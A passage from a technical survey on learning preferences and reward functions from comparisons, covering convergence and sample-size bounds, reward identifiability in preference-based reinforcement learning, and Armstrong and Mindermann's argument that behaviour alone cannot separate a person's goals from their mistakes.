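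The class must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The class of all locally strict preferences is not closed. Each u_k is locally strict, but their limit is not, because it makes 0 as good as 1 even though no number near 0 is strictly better than a number near 1.

The ideal-point model on a line meets both conditions. If the ideal point can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the limit of a sequence of ideal points also lies in that range, and no member of the class has a dip like the one in u_k. For bundles of goods, it is enough to require that each extra unit of a good raises utility by an amount between two fixed positive bounds.

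Under these conditions, if some member of the class fits the answers at every stage, the estimates converge to a single member of the class, whichever fitting preference the observer selects each time (Theorem 1). The set of fitting preferences can only shrink as answers arrive. Because the space of continuous preferences is compact (every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence), at least one member of a closed class fits all the answers. Two different members cannot both do so, because some question separates them. The observer's inductive bias therefore affects every estimate along the way but not their limit.

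If the person's true preference belongs to the class, the estimates converge to it. The observer can therefore start with a broad class and test a narrower theory within it. For example, under exponential discounting, each further period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by the same percentage. If the estimates don't approach a preference of this kind, the person doesn't discount exponentially.

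A sequence of transitive preferences can have an intransitive limit. In the limit of the u_k, 0 is as good as both 0.5 and 1, but 1 is better than 0.5. A 1974 example by Birgit Grodal shows that this can happen even if every preference in the sequence favours more of every good. Bounds on the steepness of utility also prevent intransitive limits.

### Choosing the preference with the fewest disagreements

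If the person makes mistakes, there may be no preference in the class that fits all the answers. Chambers and colleagues then draw the questions at random and, much as Braverman and Mossel do for finite lists, select the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest answers. They assume that the person chooses the better of two options more often than not, which a later section examines. The error rate may vary from pair to pair, and the observer doesn't need to know it.

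They prove that this estimator is consistent. As the number of questions grows, the probability that the estimate lies within any given distance of the true preference tends to 1. The proof assumes that the true preference belongs to a closed class of locally strict preferences, and that the random questions can reach every part of the space and almost never produce a tie.

When pairs are drawn at random from a continuum, the same pair almost never appears twice, so the observer cannot correct errors by repeating a question and must rely on answers about other pairs. If the class of candidate preferences is too flexible, one of them can fit the errors too, just as a zigzag can fit any set of answers to questions that share no options. Requiring the class to be closed prevents this overfitting in the limit.

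### How many answers the estimator needs

To find out how many answers are enough, Chambers and colleagues compare the true preference with others that are at least a distance η away from it. On average, the true preference agrees with more of the person's answers than any of these do. Let r(η) be the smallest such advantage, taken over all possible true preferences. If the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility explained below, then the number of answers needed to come within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ is at most of the order of

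ln(1/δ)/r(η)².

The square appears for the same reason as it does for near-ties, where halving the difference between two choice rates quadrupled the number of answers needed.

In the ideal-point model on a line, suppose the ideal point is at 0, the person errs 10 percent of the time, and the observer draws both options uniformly from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.1 predicts a different choice only if the midpoint of the pair lies between 0 and 0.1, which happens for 2 percent of pairs. On average, the true preference agrees with 90 percent of the answers and the estimate with 88.4 percent, an advantage of 0.016. This is the smallest advantage for any two ideal points at least 0.1 apart, because midpoints are rarest near the ends, so r(0.1) is 0.016. For a distance of 0.05 the smallest advantage is 0.004, so halving η multiplies the number of answers in the formula by 16.

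The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire for which every possible set of answers fits some member of the class. In the ideal-point example, each answer shows only whether the ideal point is above or below the pair's midpoint. Either answer to a single question fits some ideal point, but any two questions have a combination of answers that fits none. For example, if the midpoints are 0.3 and 0.6, no ideal point is both below 0.3 and above 0.6. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If every ordering of the numbers is admissible, the VC dimension is infinite, because any set of answers to a questionnaire that uses each option only once fits some ordering, however long the questionnaire is.

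*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) calculates the VC dimension of theories about bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs. It assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount.

- Under subjective expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each state and maximises the expected payoff. The VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states. With ten states, 11 answers are enough to make sure that the theory could have failed the test.
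- Choquet expected utility also allows beliefs about events that don't add up as probabilities do. The VC dimension grows exponentially, so the same test takes more than 250 answers with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty.
- Under max–min expected utility, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of its expected payoffs. With three or more states the VC dimension is infinite, so a questionnaire of any length may be unable to refute the theory.

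Some theories about cautious people are less flexible. Nunez and Schneider (2024) show in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion* that an observer can learn preferences that follow the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes.

The number of answers that guarantees an accurate estimate can be huge even for a very simple class. With the constants from the proof by Chambers and colleagues, locating the ideal point to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 280 million answers. An observer who can choose the questions, and who knows that errors are independent, needs only 15. The observer asks about five different pairs with a midpoint of 0.5 and keeps the half indicated by the majority of the answers. Doing the same at the middle of that half, and then of the remaining quarter, leaves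 a range of length 1/8. If all three majorities are right, the middle of this range is within 0.1 of the ideal point. Each majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so the confidence is above 95 percent. The general bound is much higher because it covers random questions and every class with the same VC dimension and r(η).

### Expected utility

Suppose the options are lotteries over d prizes, and the person maximises expected utility. Chambers and colleagues fix the scale by making the d utilities sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1, and measure the distance η between the true and estimated utilities. They assume that the chance of a correct choice is at least 1/2 + C × D^k, where D is the difference in expected utility and C and k are positive constants. A logistic error curve corresponds to k = 1. If the observer draws the lotteries evenly, the number of answers needed is at most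 of the order of

ln(1/δ)/η^(8(d − 1) + 4k).

With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about a million.

This overstates the difficulty, because the proof calculates the advantage of the true preference using only lotteries close to two particular ones. If we count all the pairs on which the two utility functions disagree, their share is at least proportional to η, and the typical difference in expected utility within these pairs is also proportional to η. The advantage r(η) is then at least of order η^(1 + k). With k = 1, the general formula gives a bound of ln(1/δ)/η⁴ for any number of prizes, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. Chen and Liu's estimates, which rely on a logistic error curve, need only about four times as many answers to halve the error.

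### Consumption over time

Chambers and colleagues also apply their results to plans for consumption at d dates. A plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of consumption at each date, each multiplied by that date's discount weight. They require each weight to lie between a small positive number and 1, and limit how steeply utility can rise with consumption. These limits make this class of preferences closed. Every preference in it is locally strict, because a little more consumption at every date makes any plan strictly better.

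They prove convergence for this class but derive no separate sample size. For bundles of d goods, Chambers and colleagues derive a bound on the order of ln(1/δ)/η^(4d + 2k). The chance of a correct choice now depends on the distance between the bundles. A plan with d dates is mathematically a bundle of d goods, so the bound also covers plans, provided the class has a finite VC dimension and preferences within a bounded range determine the rest. With three dates and k = 1, halving the error η multiplies the bound by 16,384.

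An observer who wants only to predict the person's choices needs far fewer answers. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, consider a person who makes no errors and values each period's payoff in proportion to its amount. To have a probability of 1 − δ of correctly predicting all but a share ε of future choices between plans drawn from the same source, the best method needs a number of answers proportional to (V + ln(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension.

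If each of T periods can have its own discount weight, V is between T − 1 and T + 1. With exponential discounting, V grows only as the logarithm of T. As the discount factor goes from 0 to 1, which of two 100-period plans is better can change at most 99 times, because the difference between their values is a polynomial in that factor. Ten questions therefore divide the discount factors into at most 991 ranges. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so at least one set fits no discount factor, and V is at most 9 if we ignore ties. For ε and δ of 5 percent, the formula gives 240 answers for a V of 9 and 2,060 for a V of 100, before the constant factor. Chase and Prasad prove that V also grows logarithmically for hyperbolic discounting, under which people are more impatient about short delays than about distant ones.

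### From a preference to a utility function

Even if the estimated preferences converge to the person's true preferences, the utility functions that represent the estimates may not converge to one that represents the true preferences. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example with expected utility. Let v be the person's true utility function, and let the nth estimate be v/n plus a constant. Each estimate ranks all lotteries correctly, but the estimates converge to a constant function, which represents total indifference. This happens even though expected-utility theory determines the utility function up to its zero point and unit.

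For lotteries over money, the remedy is to set the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and the highest to 1, as Chen and Liu do, and to assume that more money is never worse. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the utility functions converge if the preferences do. If the person maximises subjective expected utility, the estimates of the probabilities they assign to uncertain events also converge.

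### No guarantee at a fixed number of answers

Theorem 1 covers only the limit as the number of answers grows, so it doesn't state how close the estimate is after any given number of answers. The sample-size formula does, but only for classes with a finite VC dimension, and only if r(η) or a lower bound on it is known. For a closed class with an infinite VC dimension, the estimator still converges, but the theorem gives no number of answers that is enough for every preference in the class.

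If the observer allows for every locally strict preference, the estimates may not even converge to the person's true preference. After a million answers, some zigzag utility function still fits them all and ranks an untested option above every tested one, while another also fits them all but ranks that option below every tested one. The observer can exclude such functions by limiting how steeply utility may change, but cannot tell from the answers collected so far whether the person's own utility stays within that limit.

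## Rewards learned from comparisons of action sequences

An option can also be a sequence of actions, such as a route through a city or a robot's attempt to pour a drink. People can compare only a tiny share of the possible sequences, so a program that learns from their answers needs a strong assumption to rank the rest. Most programs assume that the utility of a sequence is the sum of a reward for each step. The hotel example made the same additivity assumption about criteria. Because many sequences share steps, the program can then use a few answers to rank sequences that nobody compared.

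The standard model consists of states, such as positions on a map, and actions, which lead from one state to another, sometimes at random. A reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which action a leads from state s to state s′. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards. If later rewards count for less, each reward is first multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, once for every step before it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Developers usually learn a reward function to compute such a policy.

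### Two reward functions for one route

Suppose a driver can go from a depot to a customer over a bridge or by other roads. Under one reward function, the drive to the bridge earns a reward of +5 and the drive from there to the customer earns −4. Under another, the same two steps earn 0 and +1. Both functions assign the same rewards to all other roads. Without discounting, the route over the bridge has a return of 1 under both functions, so comparisons of whole routes cannot distinguish them.

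Suppose the driver may also stop at the bridge, and stopping adds no reward. Under the first function, stopping gives a return of 5 and continuing gives 1, so stopping is better. Under the second, stopping gives 0 and continuing gives 1, so continuing is better. Comparing parts of the route would have distinguished the two functions, because the first half is better than the second half under one function and worse under the other.

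The two functions differ by a transformation called potential shaping. A potential Φ gives a number to each state, with 0 for any state in which sequences end. Shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a sequence that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the sequence ends in a final state, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it continues forever and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, so sequences with the same starting state change by the same amount. In the example, Φ is −5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, which turns +5 into 5 − 5 = 0 and −4 into −4 + 5 = 1.

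Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which depends only on where the sequences start.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function no amount of data can reveal. They group together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. If one kind of data produces finer groups than another, it leaves less open. The table shows their results for returns and comparisons, where "Bradley–Terry" means that people err as in that model, with returns as scores:

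| Unlimited data | What stays open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all parts of sequences | Nothing, for steps that can occur |
| Exact returns of whole sequences | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting point |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole sequences | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |
| Choices between lotteries over whole sequences | The same, and multiplication by a positive number |
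| Error-free comparisons of whole sequences | At least the same as for lotteries, and more in some environments |
| Error-free comparisons of all parts of sequences | Multiplication by a positive number, and more in some environments |

Data on whole sequences also reveal nothing about steps that no sequence can reach from a permitted starting point.

Each of the first five kinds of data leaves at least as much about the reward undetermined as the one above it. As with utility gaps, comparisons with errors can reveal more than comparisons without them. The first row relies on an unusual comparison between a single step and doing nothing. If the scale of the errors is known and people choose the step 73 percent of the time, its reward is 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that this result also depends on the assumed form of the errors.

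When parts of action sequences are compared without error, the environment determines what remains unknown about the rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, and both can be repeated. Taking the second action once is as good as taking the first twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. If every sequence contains only one step with a nonzero reward, there are no such ties. Any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero then leaves all comparisons unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 2 produce the same comparisons as rewards of 1 and 100.

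Error-free comparisons of parts of sequences can rule out shaping, and Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole sequences can rule out a change of scale, but neither can rule out both. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two kinds of data each rule out reward functions that the other can't, combining them always narrows the possible reward functions further than either kind does alone.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this analysis to continuous states and actions, such as a car's speed and steering angle. It concerns demonstrations, in which the learner infers the reward from an expert's behaviour. It proves that, when the expert's choices include some randomness, demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for steps that have no chance of occurring.

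Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop the assumption of completeness and let people call two sequences incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. In their model, the chance of this answer rises with the spread of the differences across objectives, while the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences. Even unlimited answers identify only the sum of the objectives exactly, which is enough to find the policy with the highest total. With two objectives, the answers don't show which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers, because some rotations change neither the sum nor the spread.

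### When the gaps matter

If the environment stays the same, Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole sequences are enough to find an optimal policy, since shaping doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Error-free comparisons may not be enough when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe road always gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. Raising the 3 to 10 changes no comparison between sequences, but it raises the risky road's expected return from 1.5 to 5, so the risky road becomes the better choice. Without randomness, error-free comparisons are enough, because the best sequence is the same under every reward function that fits them.

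Potential shaping also remains harmless in a new environment if only the probabilities of familiar steps change. It causes a problem in the bridge example because stopping is a new step. The second function would remain equivalent to the first only if it gave stopping a reward of 0 − (−5) = 5. The comparisons don't cover that step, so a learner who assumes that stopping has zero reward may choose wrongly.

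Changing the discount factor can have the same effect, because the added terms cancel only for the original γ. Suppose a direct road gives a reward of 0.9 in a single step. Without discounting, the bridge route is better under both functions. With γ = 0.7, its return is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 under the first function but 0.7 under the second, so the direct road is better under the second.

Demonstrations also leave undetermined how the reward depends on an action's outcome, which can be a much more serious problem. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, and a reward function gives 2 for sun and 0 for rain. Another that gives −10 for sun and 12 for rain has the same average, so an expert would behave identically under both. If the chance of sun rises to 90 percent, the averages become 1.8 and −7.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions that fit the old behaviour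 can have any average wherever the probabilities change. Comparisons of sequences avoid this problem because people see which outcome occurred. The problem also disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action.

### Do people judge return or regret?

These results assume that people compare parts of sequences by their returns, but people may instead judge the decisions, which can be measured by regret. The regret of a step is the return lost by taking its action and then acting optimally, instead of acting optimally from the start. The regret of a longer part is the sum of the regrets of its steps.

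Suppose a van starts 10 moves from its goal. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. In three moves, the van can collect a coin while driving away from the goal, for a return of −2, or drive towards the goal, for a return of −3. The detour has the higher return, but it leaves the van 13 moves from the goal, while the direct drive leaves it 7 moves away. The best possible totals are therefore −2 + 37 = 35 for the detour and −3 + 43 = 40 for the direct drive, so the detour has a regret of 5 and the direct drive a regret of 0.

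Whether people judge by return or by regret affects what comparisons of parts can identify. Shaping changes the returns of parts but not their regret, because it shifts the value of every action in a state equally. If the bridge route is the best one, both of its halves have zero regret under both reward functions, so a person who judges by regret is indifferent between them. A learner that assumes people judge by return would infer that the halves have equal returns, 0.5 each if the total is 1. It would then continue past the bridge when stopping becomes possible, even if the person's actual rewards for the halves are +5 and −4.

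Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices better than return and led to better learned reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can be steered towards whichever model the learner assumes. They taught participants the points for a delivery game on a grid and then asked them to compare pairs of short drives. They measured how well return or regret, calculated from the known points, predicted the answers, and compared the results with those of a control group:

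| Intervention | Participants per group | Shift towards return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the return or regret of each drive | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

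The numbers can be displayed only when the reward function is already known, so only the other three interventions are practical. In the last of these, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the question for return was about "better immediate outcomes" and the question for regret was about "better decision-making".

Two things may explain why training people on regret did not shift them towards it in a new game. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model. The control group's answers were also already close to regret, and fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on return fitted the return model.

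Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the share of learned reward functions that led to a policy achieving more than 90 percent of the possible improvement over random driving. Most interventions raised this share, but training people to judge by return lowered it, although their answers matched the return model better. The researchers attribute the drop to identifiability problems with return.

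One such problem arises because both drives in a pair have the same length. Adding 2 points to every move therefore changes no comparison by return, as long as neither drive reaches the goal early. But it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, so a van could collect more points by driving around forever than by reaching the goal.

In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Because the tunnels meant a good decision could have a bad outcome, they also considered a third model, in which people judge a drive by its return plus the best expected return from where it ends. With 10 participants per group, changing the question didn't significantly shift answers towards the intended model. The question meant to promote the third model instead shifted answers significantly towards regret.

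All these experiments used small games whose points the participants had learned. This made it possible to check their answers, but it remains unclear how well the methods work when people judge by their own values. If the rule that connects rewards to answers is also unknown, even more remains undetermined, as the next section explains.

### Acting on a set of reward functions

A learner may have to act before the answers determine a unique reward function. The feasible set contains every reward function that fits all the answers and other evidence. Most methods pick one member of this set and treat it as the true reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action, policy or estimate that minimizes the largest loss over the feasible set. For a policy, the loss is the gap between its expected return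 and the highest achievable expected return.

Suppose the feasible set at the bridge contains only the two reward functions from the example. Continuing could lose 4 if the first function is true, and stopping could lose 1 if the second is true, so the rule selects stopping. A rule that maximises the lowest possible return would select continuing, because continuing gives 1 under both functions and stopping could give 0.

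The choice also depends on which rewards are allowed. Suppose the first half of the route pays x and the second half pays 1 − x, and each must be between −5 and 5. Then x can be anything from −4 to 5. Stopping could lose 5 and continuing could lose 4, so the rule now selects continuing. Without limits, both possible losses would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to the range from 0 to 1, which also provides the common scale that the comparisons lack.

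They illustrate their method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner has only six pieces of evidence: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of sequences.

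As in UTA-GMS, the method calculates the smallest and largest differences that fit the evidence, −0.62 and 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is their midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner who picked an arbitrary member of the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The 0.82 bound holds only if the evidence is correct.

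Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that learning the feasible set from demonstrations can be impractical when there are many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They propose grading each reward function by how much return the expert loses under it. Suppose an expert who could stop at the bridge continues. Under the function that assigns +5 and −4, the expert loses 4, and under one that assigns 1.1 and −0.1, the expert loses only 0.1. The feasible set excludes both functions, but the grades show that the second almost fits the expert's behavior.

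When rewards are linear in the features, the amount of data needed to grade reward functions accurately depends on the number of features and the length of the sequences, not on the number of states. These guarantees apply to demonstrations. A similar grade for comparisons could measure how much more return a reward function gives the rejected sequence than the chosen one. UTA-GMS can similarly keep functions whose error stays within a limit.

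### How many comparisons are enough

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave the value of finite data sets to future work. The geometry of the earlier sections addresses this question for a simple class of reward functions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two known features, such as speed and comfort. As in the hotel example, the overall scale is arbitrary, so only the direction of the weights matters, and we can represent it as a point on a circle. Each error-free comparison shows which half of the circle contains this point.

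For 100 sequences, the dividing lines of all the pairs cut the circle into at most 9,900 arcs, one for each possible ordering. The observer therefore needs at least 14 questions in the worst case, and 14 are enough if each question is about the pair whose line comes closest to halving the remaining arcs.

The same picture shows how much reward an observer could lose by asking fewer questions. If suitable sequences exist for any dividing line, each answer can halve the remaining arc, so after k answers the middle of the arc is within 180/2ᵏ degrees of the true direction. If the weights are scaled to length 1 and D is the largest distance between the average feature totals of any two policies, a policy that is optimal for weights at an angle θ from the true ones loses at most 2 sin(θ/2) × D. The maximum loss is about 10 percent of D after five answers and 0.3 percent after ten, and each further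 answer halves it.

More informative answers reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers answers in which a person also states how strongly they prefer one sequence to another. If the reward is linear in p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen sequences can determine it, because each independent comparison gives one equation for the p weights. The learner seldom knows whether the reward is linear or which sequences to choose, so the paper recommends collecting many more comparisons.

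The pairs must also be varied enough, as with Chen and Liu's lotteries. Identifying a linear Bradley–Terry reward with ten features requires pairs with ten linearly independent feature differences. The model of Drago and colleagues, which allows for incomparable sequences, requires at least 55 distinct differences for ten features.

Several methods therefore choose which pairs to compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses linear programming, as UTA-GMS does, to find the informative pairs, which it defines as those whose order the error-free answers so far do not determine. For answers with errors, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose informative pairs in batches so that several people can answer in parallel. They prove limits on how much return the learner loses while collecting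 answers and on how far its final policy falls short of the best one.

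## Preferences of a person whose rationality is unknown

Every method so far assumes something about how preferences produce answers, for example that the answers are correct or that errors follow a logistic curve. Suppose an observer makes no such assumption and sees a person choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. The person may prefer A and answer correctly 80 percent of the time, or prefer B and answer wrongly 80 percent of the time. Both explanations predict the same answers, so no number of further comparisons would show which is true.

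The same reversal applies to a whole ordering. If an ordering contradicts k of m answers, its reverse contradicts the other m − k. The ordering with error rate p therefore has the same likelihood as its reverse with error rate 1 − p, which is p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k). Methods for noisy sorting avoid this problem only by requiring p to be below one half.

### Behaviour as the product of goals and planning

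*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner P, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner finds the best policy for R, while other planners can represent impatience, forgetfulness or overconfidence. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = P(R).

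"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) sets aside any shortage of data by assuming that the observer knows the person's entire policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It models the person as a reward function R and a planner P, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (P, R) fits if P(R) = π. The paper proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because P can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

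The result doesn't depend on this one odd planner. Suppose a person chooses between coffee and tea at breakfast and again after dinner. If we ignore ties and strengths of preference, there are four possible reward functions, because either drink could be better on each occasion. There are also four possible policies, because the person could choose either drink each time. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. Now suppose the person takes coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner. For each reward function, 4³ = 64 planners produce this behaviour, because they must assign the observed policy to that function but can assign any policy to the other three. An observer who considers all 256 planners equally likely therefore learns nothing about which drink the person wants on either occasion.

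When the observer knows the planner, observing the person in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves about the reward. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because it could produce any behaviour in each of them.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs, which they call degenerate. Applied to the coffee drinker, they are:

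- **No goals.** Every outcome has a reward of 0, and the planner produces coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner regardless of reward.
- **Doing what was done.** Coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner each have a reward of 1, anything else has 0, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Always choosing the worst.** Coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner each have a reward of −1, anything else has 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

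According to the first two pairs the person never makes a mistake, and according to the third the person makes one every time.

Any other pair (P, R) that produces π can also be reversed by negating both the planner and the reward function. The planner −P treats each reward function as P would treat its negative, so (−P)(R) = P(−R), and therefore (−P)(−R) = P(R) = π. This means that someone who pursues R competently behaves exactly like someone who pursues −R as badly as possible.

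The choice of pair matters when a machine acts on the inferred reward. If it infers the zero reward, all actions score the same. If it infers a reward for doing whatever the person did, it keeps serving tea after dinner, even if the person wanted coffee and kept reaching for the wrong tin. If it infers −R when the person's true reward is R, it looks for the policy with the lowest return under R, which is the worst outcome for the person.

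The expected return lost this way is the regret of the machine's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that caution offers limited protection. Suppose a machine makes ten separate decisions, each between an option worth 1 and an option worth −1, so the total lies between −10 and 10. If its policy earns v under R, it earns −v under −R. Its regrets are then 10 − v and 10 + v, which add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more. In general, for every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

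### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. An observer can turn this measure into a prior by halving an explanation's probability for every extra bit of complexity.

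Their argument has four steps:

1. A program that outputs a fitting pair (P, R) can also output π if we add the short instruction "apply P to R". No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
2. A program that outputs π can output any of the three degenerate pairs if we add another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever π does".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest fitting pair, where c is the length of the added instructions.
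4. Turning (P, R) into (−P, −R) takes only two changes of sign, and repeating the changes restores the original. The complexities of the two pairs therefore also differ by at most c bits.

The size of c depends on the language. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but we can choose languages that make this constant as large as we like. For example, a language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the added instructions are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

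In most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the constant that depends on the choice of language hardly matters. If a false theory is 20 bits simpler than a true one, its prior probability is about a million times as high, but 20 observations that are each twice as likely under the true theory cancel this advantage. Pairs that fit the same policy, however, predict the same observations, so observing the person cannot change the pairs' relative probability or remove an advantage that the choice of language gives to one of them.

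These steps show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving lotteries, the respondents disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes.

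### What the complexity argument leaves open

These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the behaviour it explains. If the brain produces behaviour roughly by computing a reasonable planner and reward, the shortest program for π might do the same. Each degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra instructions, and a search for the shortest explanation would find the reasonable pair first.

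The best answer to this objection is that a pair contains information that behaviour doesn't. From P and R together, one can calculate how large a mistake the person makes in every situation. If no short program can calculate this from the behaviour π alone, the reasonable pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a program, which is weak evidence that none exists, but the conjecture remains unproved.

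Even if the objection is right, the reversed pair is at most c bits longer than the reasonable one. If the reasonable pair were 20 bits shorter, it would be favoured by a million to one, but which pair is shorter depends on the language. Engineers often describe a control system as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language built around costs, the shortest description of a person might be a planner that minimises the negative of what the person wants. A machine that then maximised that negative would do the opposite of what it should.

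A more realistic prior might also penalise slow programs, since brains have limited time, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't remove the problem. The planner without goals takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner would normally have to check the reward of every available action, but if it receives the reward function as program code, it can recognise the form "1 for whatever π does" and run π once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

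Two preferences that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable, because a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares this with physics, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Anyone who wants predictions can use either theory. This difference between preferences and physical theories is a reply to the objection that the argument would also discredit simplicity in physics, where degenerate theories are just as easy to invent. In an example from the comments, a person drinks coffee and never takes heroin. This behaviour fits a model in which the person doesn't really want the coffee, and also one in which the person would want heroin after trying it and is mistaken to avoid it.

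### Assuming that people are mostly right

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because observing behaviour cannot establish them, and compare this to David Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must share such assumptions.

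One modest assumption is that, for every pair, a person chooses their preferred option more than half of the time. This rules out the possibility that their preferences are the reverse of their usual choices, without specifying the error rate. The convergence results of Chambers and colleagues depend on this assumption. Under it, a person who chose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons probably prefers A.

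The assumption fails if a bias affects most answers to the same question. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of the same people choose 100 dollars immediately over 110 dollars the next day. Counting their answers cannot show whether they simply value immediate money more or want to be patient and make the same mistake nearly every time.

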